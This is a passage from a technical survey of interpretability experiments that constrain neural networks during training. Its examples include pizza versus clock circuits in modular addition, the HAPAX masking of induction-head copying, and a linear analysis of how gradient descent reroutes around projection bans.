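If the score depends only on the difference, q is 0. Pizza networks typically fall between 0 and 0.4 and clock networks between 0.4 and 1. The two example networks had values of 0.17 and 0.85.

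Circle isolation removes everything from the embeddings except one circle. With only one circle left, the constant-attention network failed completely at certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not vary with the difference. The constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of all pairs right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in this network's scores after isolation, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

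Constant attention is a special case of ordinary attention. A transformer whose query weights are zero attends equally to everything, and larger value weights can compensate for any difference in scale. The pizza networks therefore refute the claim that every solution in the ordinary architecture uses the clock. Ordinary training can also find the pizza algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues showed when, after several attempts with a wide network and full attention, they got a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. They also saw a pizza-like pattern that appeared early in the training of a network with full attention and later faded.

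The division into two algorithms covers only some of the networks. Of the one-layer networks that reached 100 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs, only 34.31 per cent had embeddings that formed clean circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those algorithms unexplained. They also excluded runs that did not reach 100 per cent accuracy, so their plots can't show whether fixing attention made failure more likely.

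### Whether the route really changed

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later disputed that the clock and the pizza are different solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 has remainders of 3 and 10. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several circles together leave only one. McCracken and colleagues found this scheme in networks with constant attention, networks with learned attention and plain MLPs. In their account, clock and pizza circuits can still be different ways of carrying it out.

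Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't arise in practice. The signals entering the MLP would form a circle if attention added the angles, and a filled disc if it averaged the vectors. The researchers downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published clock network and found a disc almost identical to the pizza network's. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. The distributions of these pairs were nearly the same for constant and learned attention. A network that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, instead of added together, had a clearly different geometry.

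The disc in the published clock network is good evidence that its attention layer doesn't do what the clock algorithm describes. The networks still differ in distance irrelevance, which Zhong and colleagues measured at the output. So fixing attention changed how the networks' scores behave, but it may have changed the internal computation much less than the two names suggest. If an experimenter defined the mechanism as "adds angles in the attention layer", the ordinary network may never have had it, and the ban would then have removed nothing.

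A constraint can also change a circuit's size without changing its algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs on modular addition while giving every neuron in one layer a learning signal of equal size. The effective number of neurons rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256, but the networks still computed the answer with the same few frequencies.

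### Uniform attention and a spherical constraint

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026) used architectural bans to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. Yildirim trained one-layer transformers to do addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs, and tested two constraints, separately and together.

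Uniform attention gives each of the three tokens in the prompt (the two numbers and an equals sign) a third of the attention. The spherical constraint rescales every token's residual-stream vector to length 1 before and after each layer, so the network can store information only in the vector's direction. It also limits the size of the output scores, but it does not restrict attention.

As a control, Yildirim trained the same designs on S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network takes two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. The table shows results for networks with LayerNorm, a standard way of rescaling vectors, and for spherical networks trained without weight decay, a common method of keeping weights small. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

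| Design | Addition modulo 113 | Rearrangements (S5) |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, learned attention | 10 of 10 runs succeeded, after 54,160 epochs on average | 8 of 10 succeeded, after 39,900 epochs on average |
| Sphere, learned attention | 10 of 10 succeeded, after 2,480 epochs on average | 0 of 10 succeeded |
| LayerNorm, uniform attention | 10 of 10 reached 100% | 0 of 5 reached 100%, but peak accuracy averaged 99.12% |
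| Sphere, uniform attention | 10 of 10 reached 100% | 0 of 5 reached 100%, and peak accuracy averaged 2.41% |

The spherical constraint made learning addition more than 20 times faster. At a higher learning rate the speedup was smaller, with learning taking 820 epochs instead of 7,800. A ban can therefore speed up training if it removes options that were slowing it down.

Yildirim reports that uniform attention removes the delay as well. The evidence for this is weaker, because the paper gives only peak accuracies and the training curves of one seed, with no average time to success. The uniform-attention runs also used a different optimiser setting, which could have affected their speed. The results do show that networks can learn modular addition reliably without choosing where to attend. The two constraints can also interact with other settings. When Yildirim combined them and kept weight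 decay on, only 6 of 10 runs reached 100 per cent accuracy.

Yildirim expected the sphere to favour the clock and describes the pizza as relying on memorisation, although the pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues studied were perfectly accurate on unseen pairs. To check the algorithm, Yildirim kept only the five strongest frequencies in the output, which preserved more than 99 per cent accuracy in successful networks. This check can't distinguish between the clock and the pizza, since both use a few frequencies.

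On S5, every spherical network fitted its training data perfectly but stayed near chance on new pairs. Yildirim concludes that the sphere helps only when it matches the structure of the task, as it does with the circles of modular addition. The failure rules out the idea that the sphere speeds up learning in general, but it is weaker evidence that a mismatch with the task was the cause. Yildirim had raised the learning rate for every design on S5, because none had learned the task at the earlier rates, and did not tune the sphere separately. The time limit was also tight, since one successful run with another standard form of rescaling took 91,600 of the 100,000 epochs allowed.

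The S5 result shows that uniform attention still lets through information about order, although Yildirim describes it as making the network indifferent to the order of its inputs. A network that ignored order would give the same answer for both orders of a pair. Only 840 of the 14,400 ordered pairs in S5 have the same answer both ways, so such a network could be right on at most 53 per cent of all pairs. The trained networks were about 99 per cent accurate on unseen pairs. If the network adds a position vector to each token, the information probably gets through in the rescaling before attention. Rescaling changes a token's vector by an amount that depends on both the token and its position, so the average of the three vectors changes when the two rearrangements swap places.

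### Learning position without position encodings

A similar leak occurs in language models built without any position encodings. As *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains, a transformer that has neither position encodings nor a mask treats every reordering of a text alike. But most language models have a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones, and the mask reveals position. Suppose every text begins with the same marker and a head attends equally to every token the mask allows. At position i, the marker gets 1/i of the attention, so the head's output reveals i.

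Removing position encodings therefore doesn't ban the use of position, and a solution may still exist. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) proves that transformers without position encodings are still Turing complete (able in principle to carry out any computation) when attention covers a sliding window of recent tokens. The proof needs only one layer with one head.

A model without position encodings can still represent position, but learning to do so is harder. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), such a model had a higher loss than one with rotary encodings throughout training on 16 billion tokens. At the start of training, the gradients that push heads to favour particular positions were far smaller without the encodings, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

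The mask most directly gives a token's absolute position, but a previous-token head needs relative position, the distance between two tokens. The most recent work, *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026), attributes relative position in attention layers without position encodings to local mixing, the blending of information from neighbouring tokens. The smeared keys that let one-layer models learn in context are a simple example of local mixing.

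## Removing the reward for a mechanism: the induction-head experiments

Fixing a network's attention changes what it can compute. Researchers can instead leave the architecture alone and stop rewarding the predictions that a mechanism is good at. The most thorough experiment of this kind is HAPAX, which Şahin and colleagues first described in November 2025 in a paper then titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying*. They have since revised the paper. The name comes from "hapax legomenon", a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX trains a language model on ordinary text but does not reward it for predicting any token that an induction head could have copied from earlier in the text. If few-shot learning arises from induction heads, as Olsson and colleagues hypothesized, a model trained this way should be bad at it.

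Şahin and colleagues first tried to suppress induction heads directly, by penalising their attention pattern and by resetting heads as they formed. The models kept copying or rebuilt the heads, so the researchers tried removing the reward for the mechanism instead.

### The masking rule

HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if the same token has already followed the same predecessor in the current context window, which holds 2,048 tokens. The masked positions are

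M = { j : (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some i < j },

and the loss is the average of −log p(xₜ) over all positions t outside M. The model still reads the masked tokens, but its predictions of them don't count.

In the text "the black cat saw the black dog near the black cat", each word is one token. The first four words all count because they contain no repeated pair. The results for the remaining words are as follows.

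| Token to predict | Token before it | What followed that token earlier | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | saw | nothing | Yes |
| black | the | black | No |
| dog | black | cat | Yes |
| near | dog | nothing | Yes |
| the | near | nothing | Yes |
| black | the | black | No |
| cat | black | cat, dog | No |

The word "the" counts each time, although it is a repeat, because an induction head could not have predicted it from "saw" or "near".

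The row for "dog" shows a side effect of the rule. An induction head would predict "cat" there and be wrong. At every position that counts towards the loss, whatever followed the current token earlier is the wrong answer, because the rule would otherwise have masked the position. HAPAX therefore removes the reward for copying and also penalises it. A head could reduce the loss by finding the earlier match and lowering the probability of the token that followed it. This encourages a HAPAX model to avoid repetition, which affects how to interpret its test results.

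### Did the ban work?

Şahin and colleagues trained two models, each with 1 billion weights, from the same random starting point, one normally and one with HAPAX. They followed the recipe of Pythia, a family of open models that researchers often use to study training. They report training for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX masked 31.7 per cent.

To check that the manipulation had worked, Şahin and colleagues gave each model a sequence of 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and tested whether it predicted the 25th. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model suddenly developed 12 heads with prefix-matching scores above 80 per cent, while the HAPAX model developed only one, gradually, over about 1,800 steps.

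The researchers also tested 28 extractive tasks, which are few-shot tasks whose answer is in the prompt. In one of them, the examples show that the model should pick the first word of a list, so that "pen cloud window" gives "pen". The HAPAX model did worse than the ordinary model on 23 of the 24 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. On picking the first of three words, it scored 19.1 per cent, against 94.9 for the ordinary model. Picking one of the three at random would score 33 per cent, so the HAPAX model was probably avoiding copying rather than just failing at it. Its accuracy at continuing repeated passages from Wikipedia also fell during training.

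A manipulation check needs behavioural tests like these as well as a count of induction heads. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave language models an output component that points to an earlier position and copies the token there. The rest of the network then relied on fewer induction heads, but the models became better at retrieving information from their context. In one version, accuracy at finding a seven-digit number in filler text rose from 14.3 to 99.4 per cent. Someone who only counted induction heads could have concluded that copying had declined.

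In the HAPAX model, the induction heads and the copying behaviour both declined, but neither disappeared. The model kept about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy at repeating random tokens.

### The random-mask control

A model that learns from a third fewer predictions might copy badly because it has learned less of everything. Şahin and colleagues checked this with a sham ban, a control constraint of the same size and kind that doesn't target the mechanism. They trained a third model, masking the same number of positions in each context window but choosing them at random, and compared the three models at step 5,000.

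| Training | Repetition accuracy | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 nats |
| Random mask | 93.5% | 2.70 nats |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 nats |

The random mask had almost no effect, so HAPAX reduces copying because of which tokens it masks, not how many. The HAPAX model's higher loss on held-out text also comes mostly from reduced copying, because that text includes the repeated pairs that the model never learned to predict. On tokens that an induction head could not predict, the HAPAX model had a lower loss than the ordinary model.

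At step 5,000 the HAPAX model's repetition accuracy was 86 per cent below the ordinary model's, but by the end of training the gap had narrowed to 66 per cent. This suggests that the model regained some copying ability.

The random-mask run stopped at step 5,000 for lack of computing power. In two further pairs of runs, few-shot accuracy, measured with the right answer kept out of the examples, was still below 3 per cent at step 3,000, so the control ended soon after the ability had begun to develop. It shows that masking a third of the tokens doesn't prevent copying, but not how it affects few-shot learning by the end of training. The control also doesn't match HAPAX exactly, because repeated pairs tend to be easier to predict than tokens chosen at random.

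### Tasks whose answers are not in the question

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the new case. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo". Each prompt in this test had five examples. Every model did better with five examples than with one on most tasks, so the models were learning something from the prompt and not only recalling facts.

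On this test the HAPAX model averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6 per cent. The HAPAX model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the two models differed significantly.

But some of these answers can be copied from the prompt. In one task, the model must name the instrument a given musician plays, and there are only four possible answers. If the four were equally common, the right one would appear among five random examples about 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76), and a model that repeated the answer from a random example would be right 25 per cent of the time. The ordinary model scored 23.9 per cent. When Şahin and colleagues reran all the tasks using only examples whose answers differed from the required one, the ordinary model's score on this task fell to zero. It had apparently been repeating instruments from the prompt without matching them to musicians.

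The table gives average accuracy for each family of tasks on both versions of the test.

| Tasks | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling, capitalisation and word length (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
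| Translating single words into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

When the examples did not include the correct answer, the HAPAX model led by 22.1 to 15.1 per cent overall and did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was significant. This version of the test removes the points a model can earn by repeating answers from the examples. On the standard test, those points almost completely hid the HAPAX model's advantage on factual tasks.

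The sentence-level tasks are the clearest exception to the claim that few-shot learning survived. They involve sorting news stories by topic, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and answering common-sense questions. On the standard version of the sentiment task, the HAPAX model scored 17.4 per cent against 64.6 for the ordinary model. Part of the ordinary model's score comes from repeating labels, but classifying text from a prompt normally involves reusing labels from the examples, so a model that can't do this has lost a useful few-shot ability.

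Excluding the answer can also favour the HAPAX model. The sentiment task has two labels, so when the right one is missing, all five examples carry the wrong one. A model that has learned to avoid repetition will then tend to give the right answer even if it hasn't judged the text. Results from a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion weights, give good reason to suspect this happened. The HAPAX model scored 28.8 per cent on the standard sentiment task and 86.7 per cent when every example had the wrong label. Understanding the text better would not explain why it did so much worse when the right label could appear in the examples.

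The fairest evidence comes from tasks where the answer was rarely among the examples, so excluding it makes hardly any difference. The HAPAX model turned present-tense verbs into the past tense with 78.2 per cent accuracy, against 55.3 for the ordinary model, and made singular nouns plural with 76.6 per cent accuracy, against 63.9. The ordinary model may still have scored lower because it repeated the word it was supposed to change. These results are therefore strong evidence that the HAPAX model can learn such tasks from a prompt, but weaker evidence that it learns them better than the ordinary model.

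### The older measure of in-context learning

HAPAX eliminated in-context learning by Olsson and colleagues' measure, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In the two further pairs of runs, the ordinary models' drop peaked at 0.45 nats around step 1,600 and then levelled off at 0.42. The HAPAX models' drop stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning that loss was higher at the 500th token than at the 50th. Later positions have more earlier text to repeat, so a model that avoids repetition is at a greater disadvantage there.

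Şahin and colleagues then limited the measure to texts in which neither of the two tokens could be copied. They found no significant difference between the models on these texts, and both improved gradually. The sudden jump that first drew attention to induction heads therefore seems to come mostly from learning to copy. This fits the ablation results of Yin and Steinhardt, who recommend calling the older measure "token-loss difference" to avoid confusing it with few-shot learning.

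### A stricter mask

Exact matching could still let a model get some reward for copying, through tokens that are nearly the same. The tokens for "National" with and without a leading space are different, but their embeddings in the ordinary model have a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Şahin and colleagues closed this loophole with Thresholded-HAPAX, which masks a token if an earlier pair is similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.3 for both members of the pair. At this threshold, each token has about four others that count as matches, and the rule masks 52.5 per cent of the training text.

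Repetition accuracy fell by 89 per cent relative to the ordinary model. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks also fell, to 10.9 per cent on the standard test and 12.8 per cent with the answer excluded.

This decline may have occurred because the copying that survived the milder ban had helped the first HAPAX model with abstractive tasks, or because the stricter mask removed too much useful training signal. Şahin and colleagues favour the second explanation. Accuracy at translation rose to 7.9 per cent, the highest of the three models. They think translation avoided the decline because words in different languages usually have dissimilar embeddings, so the mask leaves that training signal in place. They did not train a model with a random 52.5 per cent of its tokens masked, which would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

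Individual tasks still provide useful evidence. Thresholded-HAPAX named the capitals of countries with 29.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 29.6 for the ordinary model, although it had lost most of its ability to copy. This result is compatible with lost training signal causing the average deficit, but harder to reconcile with few-shot learning depending on copying in general.

### Why some prefix matching survives

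Prefix matching did not disappear under HAPAX, even though copying had become a disadvantage. Şahin and colleagues suggest that it persists partly because previous-token heads are useful for purposes besides copying, such as assembling words from fragments, and because some later heads may happen to start with random weights that respond to the information those heads write.

They tested this by patching, which means inserting the internal activity of one network into another. At step 5,000, the fourth layer of the ordinary model contained a strong previous-token head, but neither that layer nor any earlier one contained a strong prefix-matching head. They inserted the fourth layer's output into the same model before training. The highest prefix-matching score among heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the top five prefix-matching heads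 in the fully trained ordinary model. Two of the top three prefix-matching heads in the HAPAX model, which began with the same weights, responded to the patch.

The experiment is good evidence that starting weights influence which heads end up matching prefixes. It explains much less about how strong the matching becomes, since 0.122 is far below the 0.8 that the strongest HAPAX head exceeded. The masking rule could also explain the rest. A head has to find the earlier match before it can lower the probability of a repeated continuation, so HAPAX rewards prefix matching as long as the head suppresses what it finds. That would also explain why six of the HAPAX model's ten strongest prefix-matching heads suppress the correct token. Researchers could test this by also masking the positions where copying would give a wrong answer, which would remove the penalty for copying along with the reward.

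### How far the result generalises

Most of the detailed results compare a single pair of 1-billion-weight networks. The significance tests show that the two networks' scores on a task differ by more than the choice of test questions would explain, but the tests don't measure how much the scores would change with another training seed. Some of the gaps between the networks are only a few percentage points.

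The broad pattern held in two further pairs of runs, which used different seeds, different hardware and a different numerical format, and trained for 18,000 steps. In the ordinary models, 8 and 9 heads passed the 80 per cent threshold for prefix matching, compared with 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models. With the answer excluded, few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time in both kinds of model.

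The result also held at 2.8 billion weights. After 25,000 steps, the HAPAX model averaged 25.2 per cent on the standard test, compared with 23.0 for the ordinary model, and 30.3 compared with 18.4 when the answer was excluded. These models are small by current standards, and their accuracy on many tasks is low. Abilities that appear only in larger models, such as more complex reasoning from examples, might depend on induction heads in ways these tasks can't reveal.

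### Turning induction heads up and down

HAPAX either counts a token fully or leaves it out. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used a graded version of this idea to prevent, speed up or strengthen induction heads. Their transformer was much smaller, with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs.

Instead of applying a rule about repeated pairs, they chose tokens according to how the network's heads responded to them. For each token in its context, they estimated a quantity called susceptibility for each head:

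χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

The covariance is over many small random variations of the trained weights. φ is the rise in average loss when only that head's weights vary, ℓ is the loss on the token, and L is the average loss. The susceptibility predicts how giving the token slightly more weight in training would change how far the head's weights can vary without raising the loss.

With 16 heads, every token gets 16 susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet combined them into a single score z using principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table of numbers. The score is strongly negative for tokens that complete a repeated pair. They then trained new models in which tokens with z below −2 had weight a in the loss and tokens with z above 0 had weight 1. The weight changed linearly in between, so with a = 0 a token with z = −1 had weight 0.5. They trained four models with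 different random seeds for each of four values of a.

| Weight a on induction-like tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Induction heads hardly formed |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Induction heads formed earlier and matched prefixes more strongly |
| 4 | The same, and often with three induction heads |

Raising the weights made induction heads form sooner. If reweighting merely disrupted training, we would expect raising the weights to do damage too. The two-way effect therefore strengthens the case that repeated pairs in the training text drive the formation of induction heads, which is the assumption behind HAPAX.

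Setting the weight to zero also changed how heads responded to word fragments, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention wasn't perfectly targeted. On the original text, the models trained with zero weight had the highest loss, and even those trained with extra weight had higher loss than the ordinary ones. These comparisons use one seed for each setting. Computing the susceptibilities used to choose the tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, whereas HAPAX only has to compare pairs of tokens.

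Wang and Murfet's results show that training data can control whether induction heads form. They do not show whether anything else depends on those heads, because the models were not tested on few-shot tasks.

### Which claims about need are affected

In the first version of their paper, Şahin and colleagues concluded that inductive copying "is not essential" for learning abstractive tasks from a prompt. In the revised version, they conclude that the developmental link between the two is weaker than researchers had assumed. The revised wording fits the evidence better, because the ban was soft and the mechanism never fully disappeared.

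HAPAX most directly weakens the claim that a model must suddenly form many strong induction heads before it can learn abstractive tasks from examples. The HAPAX models skipped that stage and acquired the ability at about the same time as the ordinary models. Function-vector heads also still developed under HAPAX, which counts against the strong form of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to those heads. Yin and Steinhardt had themselves noted a difficulty for the conjecture, which is that some function-vector heads never scored highly on induction.

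A weaker stepping-stone claim could still be true, because one strong prefix-matching head and a third of the usual copying accuracy might be enough to support abstractive learning. Since some induction remains, HAPAX also doesn't refute the claim that every solution contains at least some.

The poor results on extractive tasks don't show that those tasks need induction heads either. HAPAX penalised repetition itself, so it would have discouraged any mechanism that copies tokens, not just induction heads.

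Ordinary models may still rely on their induction heads, even if another model learns to do without most of them. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova ablated a small share of the induction heads in two trained models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32 per cent, to near chance. How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that models that gained layers during training or reused the same layers several times relied more on induction heads than a standard model did, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting later tokens.

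Finally, HAPAX targets only token-by-token copying. It still rewards heads that copy whole words by their meaning whenever that meaning recurs in different words. When Feucht and colleagues ablated such heads, trained models became worse at translation and at producing synonyms and antonyms. The HAPAX models' success at translation is therefore not evidence that models can do without induction if the term includes copying by meaning.

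## Why gradient descent finds another route

Before Şahin and colleagues turned to masking, they penalised induction heads directly, and their models rebuilt the heads or kept copying. In a small enough network, a few lines of algebra show why this rerouting happens so readily. Fel and colleagues analysed a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, using a projection as the ban.

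### The two-layer model

The network's input x is a list of numbers, each measuring one feature. The ban targets the feature measured by x_b. The first layer turns x into a hidden vector z = Wx, and the output is w·z. Each column of W is the vector that one feature contributes to z, so the column W_b is the network's encoding of the blocked feature.

The network first trains normally until it makes the best possible use of every feature. The researchers then find the direction a in which W_b points and insert a projection P that deletes it:

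Pz = z − (a·z)a, where a has length 1.

The output becomes w·Pz, and training continues with the projection in place. If W_b lay exactly along a, the blocked feature no longer affects the output.

This setup assumes that the blocked feature has its own direction, which isn't guaranteed. A two-layer linear network with one output, trained from small starting weights, ends up putting every feature it uses on a single direction. Fel and colleagues therefore initialized W with perpendicular columns to stand in for a network with broad earlier training.

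Let the loss be half the squared error, let e be the output minus the target, and let E[·] be the average over examples. Gradient descent then moves the weights as follows:

w moves along −PW E[e x]

W moves along −(Pw) E[e x]ᵀ

Both movements have passed through P, so neither has a component along a. The deleted direction receives no gradient, and the old encoding of the feature stays there, unchanged and unused.

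The column for the blocked feature moves along

−(Pw) E[e x_b].

Before the ban, E[e x_b] was zero because training had removed any error that the feature could explain. The ban takes the feature out of the prediction, so the errors now correlate with it. If the feature has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, E[e x_b] becomes −β, where β is the feature's weight in the best prediction. W_b therefore starts to grow along Pw at the first step. Pw is the part of w that remains after the projection, and it is the direction the output already uses to read the other features.

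The ban thus creates the error that drives the rerouting. The other route starts growing at full speed even when the projection deletes direction a perfectly, so its growth doesn't depend on an incomplete deletion. A manipulation check that measures only direction a would still pass, because nothing gets through there. In this linear model, a strong enough penalty on direction a has the same effect as the projection, so the result also covers the extreme case of a soft ban.

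The transformers with frozen query and key weights formed induction heads in much the same way, using the frozen weights as a fixed projection of the earlier heads' output.

### How quickly the feature returns

The speed is easiest to calculate with w held fixed. Let c be the blocked feature's current effect on the output, which is (Pw)·W_b. The average E[e x_b] is then c − β, so

c′ = |Pw|²(β − c), and c = β(1 − e^(−|Pw|²t)).

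Half of the effect returns after a time t = ln 2/|Pw|², however large β is. Each step advances t by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01 this takes about 69 steps if |Pw| = 1 and about 6,900 steps if |Pw| = 0.1.

Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ and the hidden vector has two entries. Each unit of x₁ adds (1, 0) to the hidden vector, each unit of x₂ adds (0, 1), and w = (1, 1). The ban deletes the second entry, which leaves Pw = (1, 0) and an output of x₁. After one step of training, each unit of x₂ adds (0.01, 1) instead of (0, 1). By step 69 it adds about (0.5, 1), and the output is x₁ + 0.5x₂.

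Now let x₁ contribute (10, 0) and let w = (0.1, 1). This network gives the same outputs as the previous one before the ban and immediately after it. But the first step now adds only 0.001 to the encoding of x₂, which the output multiplies by 0.1, so the feature returns a hundred times more slowly. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore differ greatly in how fast they recover from the same ban.

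In practice the reading weight w trains too, so it can grow from a small value. Suppose a network has no other features and only one direction left, which the output reads with a weight of 0.1. Half of the effect returns after about 300 steps if the reading and writing weights both train, compared with 6,900 if the reading weight is fixed. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so growth is slow at first and then accelerates. If both weights were exactly zero, neither would receive a gradient and the route would never form, even though a solution using it exists. Rerouting is therefore faster when a later part of the network already reads the new route than when the reading weight also has to grow.

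### Recovery through a substitute

A network may also make up for a blocked feature by relying more on correlated features. Fel and colleagues solved this case too, again with the output weights fixed. In their solution, recovery has a fast phase with rate |Pw|²(1 + ρ) and a slow phase with rate |Pw|²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the blocked feature and the best substitute.

With ρ = 0.95, |Pw| = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, only 2 per cent of the extra loss caused by the ban remains after about 190 steps, but the blocked feature has regained just 53 per cent of its former effect. Without a substitute, it would have to regain 86 per cent for the loss to fall that far. In the slow phase, the network gradually shifts weight from the substitute back to the blocked feature, and the remaining gap halves about every 1,400 steps. Two experimenters could therefore measure almost the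 same loss under the same ban but find different routes because one trained for longer.

### Networks with many layers

Residual networks, which include transformers and many image classifiers, are built from blocks that share a residual stream. Suppose the ban deletes a direction from the stream after block j. Let r_j be the stream at that point and F the function computed by the rest of the network, so the output is F(Pr_j). The counterpart of w is ∇F, the direction in the stream that the output is most sensitive to.

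Each block adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so every earlier block has a direct path to the ban. Along that path, each of these blocks receives the same training signal, the error times P∇F. If a block's inputs contain the blocked feature, gradient descent immediately pushes the block to write that feature in directions that later layers already read. The blocks in between carry additional signal, but rerouting doesn't depend on it.

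The deleted direction is also less thoroughly frozen than in the two-layer model, because only the output weights of block j receive no gradient along it. Earlier blocks can keep writing the feature there, since a block in between may read it and copy it elsewhere before the projection removes it. Attention can bring the feature in from another token, and blocks after the ban can write along the deleted direction again. To keep that direction empty, researchers would have to repeat the projection after every later block.

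Fel and colleagues saw the predicted movement in image classifiers. They trained networks to distinguish land birds from waterbirds, using pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird. They penalised reliance on the direction that encoded the background. When they kept the penalty on the original direction, the encoding moved to a new one. Recalculating the penalised direction every 50 steps raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from about 85 to 95 per cent, which suggests that the networks had been using the new encoding to classify birds. In a related experiment with a linear deletion recalculated at every step, the new part of the encoding outgrew the original part within 20 steps in one of two architectures. They measured this growth before the deletion took effect, so it shows that the encoding moved, but not that the network found a working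 route around the ban.

### When the ban does the damage

Rerouting along Pw puts the blocked feature in the same place as the features the network is allowed to use. In the two-entry example, x₂ shares the first entry with x₁ after 69 steps. If an experimenter finds x₂ there and deletes that entry too, the network also loses x₁ and its output is constant. A network using x₁ alone would do better, so this failure doesn't show that the task is impossible without x₂.

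Fel and colleagues tested repeated deletion in a small residual network, with one block before the ban and one after it, trained to predict a yes-or-no label from six useful features and the blocked one. In a single run for each setting, they recalculated the deleted direction every 20, 50 or 100 steps to follow the feature as it moved. Just after a fresh deletion, accuracy was about 0.50, which is chance. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it. Losing the feature therefore explains only about half of the gap between 0.806 and 0.50, and the rest comes from damage to features the ban was meant to leave intact.

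A version with five seeds supports part of this result. The researchers left the first projection in place, let the network reroute, and measured what a fresh deletion would do. A deletion does the most damage soon after rerouting. During the first 1,000 of the 6,000 steps, accuracy after the deletion was between 0.42 and 0.56, although 0.608 was possible without the feature. Over the last 2,000 steps, it was between 0.57 and 0.60, because the blocked feature and the useful ones slowly move apart as training continues.

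With five seeds, however, deleting afresh every 20 steps did not reduce accuracy to chance. For the first few hundred steps, accuracy after each deletion stayed at about 0.60 or higher, close to the best possible without the feature. It then rose, and by steps 600 to 800 it was within 0.01 of the best possible with the feature. A linear ban can leave the information in a nonlinear form, and these networks had learned to use it in that form.

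The nonlinear route developed much more slowly than the linear one, which was complete within 100 steps when the projection stayed fixed. A random network already contains weak nonlinear traces of the feature, but at first no later layer makes good use of them, so strengthening them barely lowers the loss. The block after the ban had to learn to use the nonlinear form while the block before it learned to produce it. When Fel and colleagues removed the later block, to which the ban didn't apply, and left only a linear output, the network never found the nonlinear route. Its accuracy fell to chance after about 600 steps of repeated deletion.

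Features can also overlap before any rerouting. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied autoencoders, networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. These compressed 16 features into 4 hidden numbers, so some features had to share directions. If the encodings of features A and B have a cosine similarity of ρ, deleting B's direction leaves 1 − ρ² of the squared length of A's encoding, which is 75 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and 19 per cent at ρ = 0.9. When A and B point in opposite directions, none of A's encoding remains. In 30 networks with A and B set up that way, deleting B's direction raised the average squared error on A from 0.0203 to 0.0457.

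Such pairs can also arise without being built in. When Samanta and colleagues let the networks learn their own encodings, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs. The count rose to 116 of 240 when they most strongly discouraged the two features from appearing together.

If the directions are not exactly parallel or opposite, an oblique projection can delete B and keep A intact, but it has to stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 at ρ = 0.9. Another option is to scale down the weights that produce B's output instead of deleting B's direction. This left the error on A unchanged, but it also left the information about B in place, so it is better suited to banning a feature's use than its presence.

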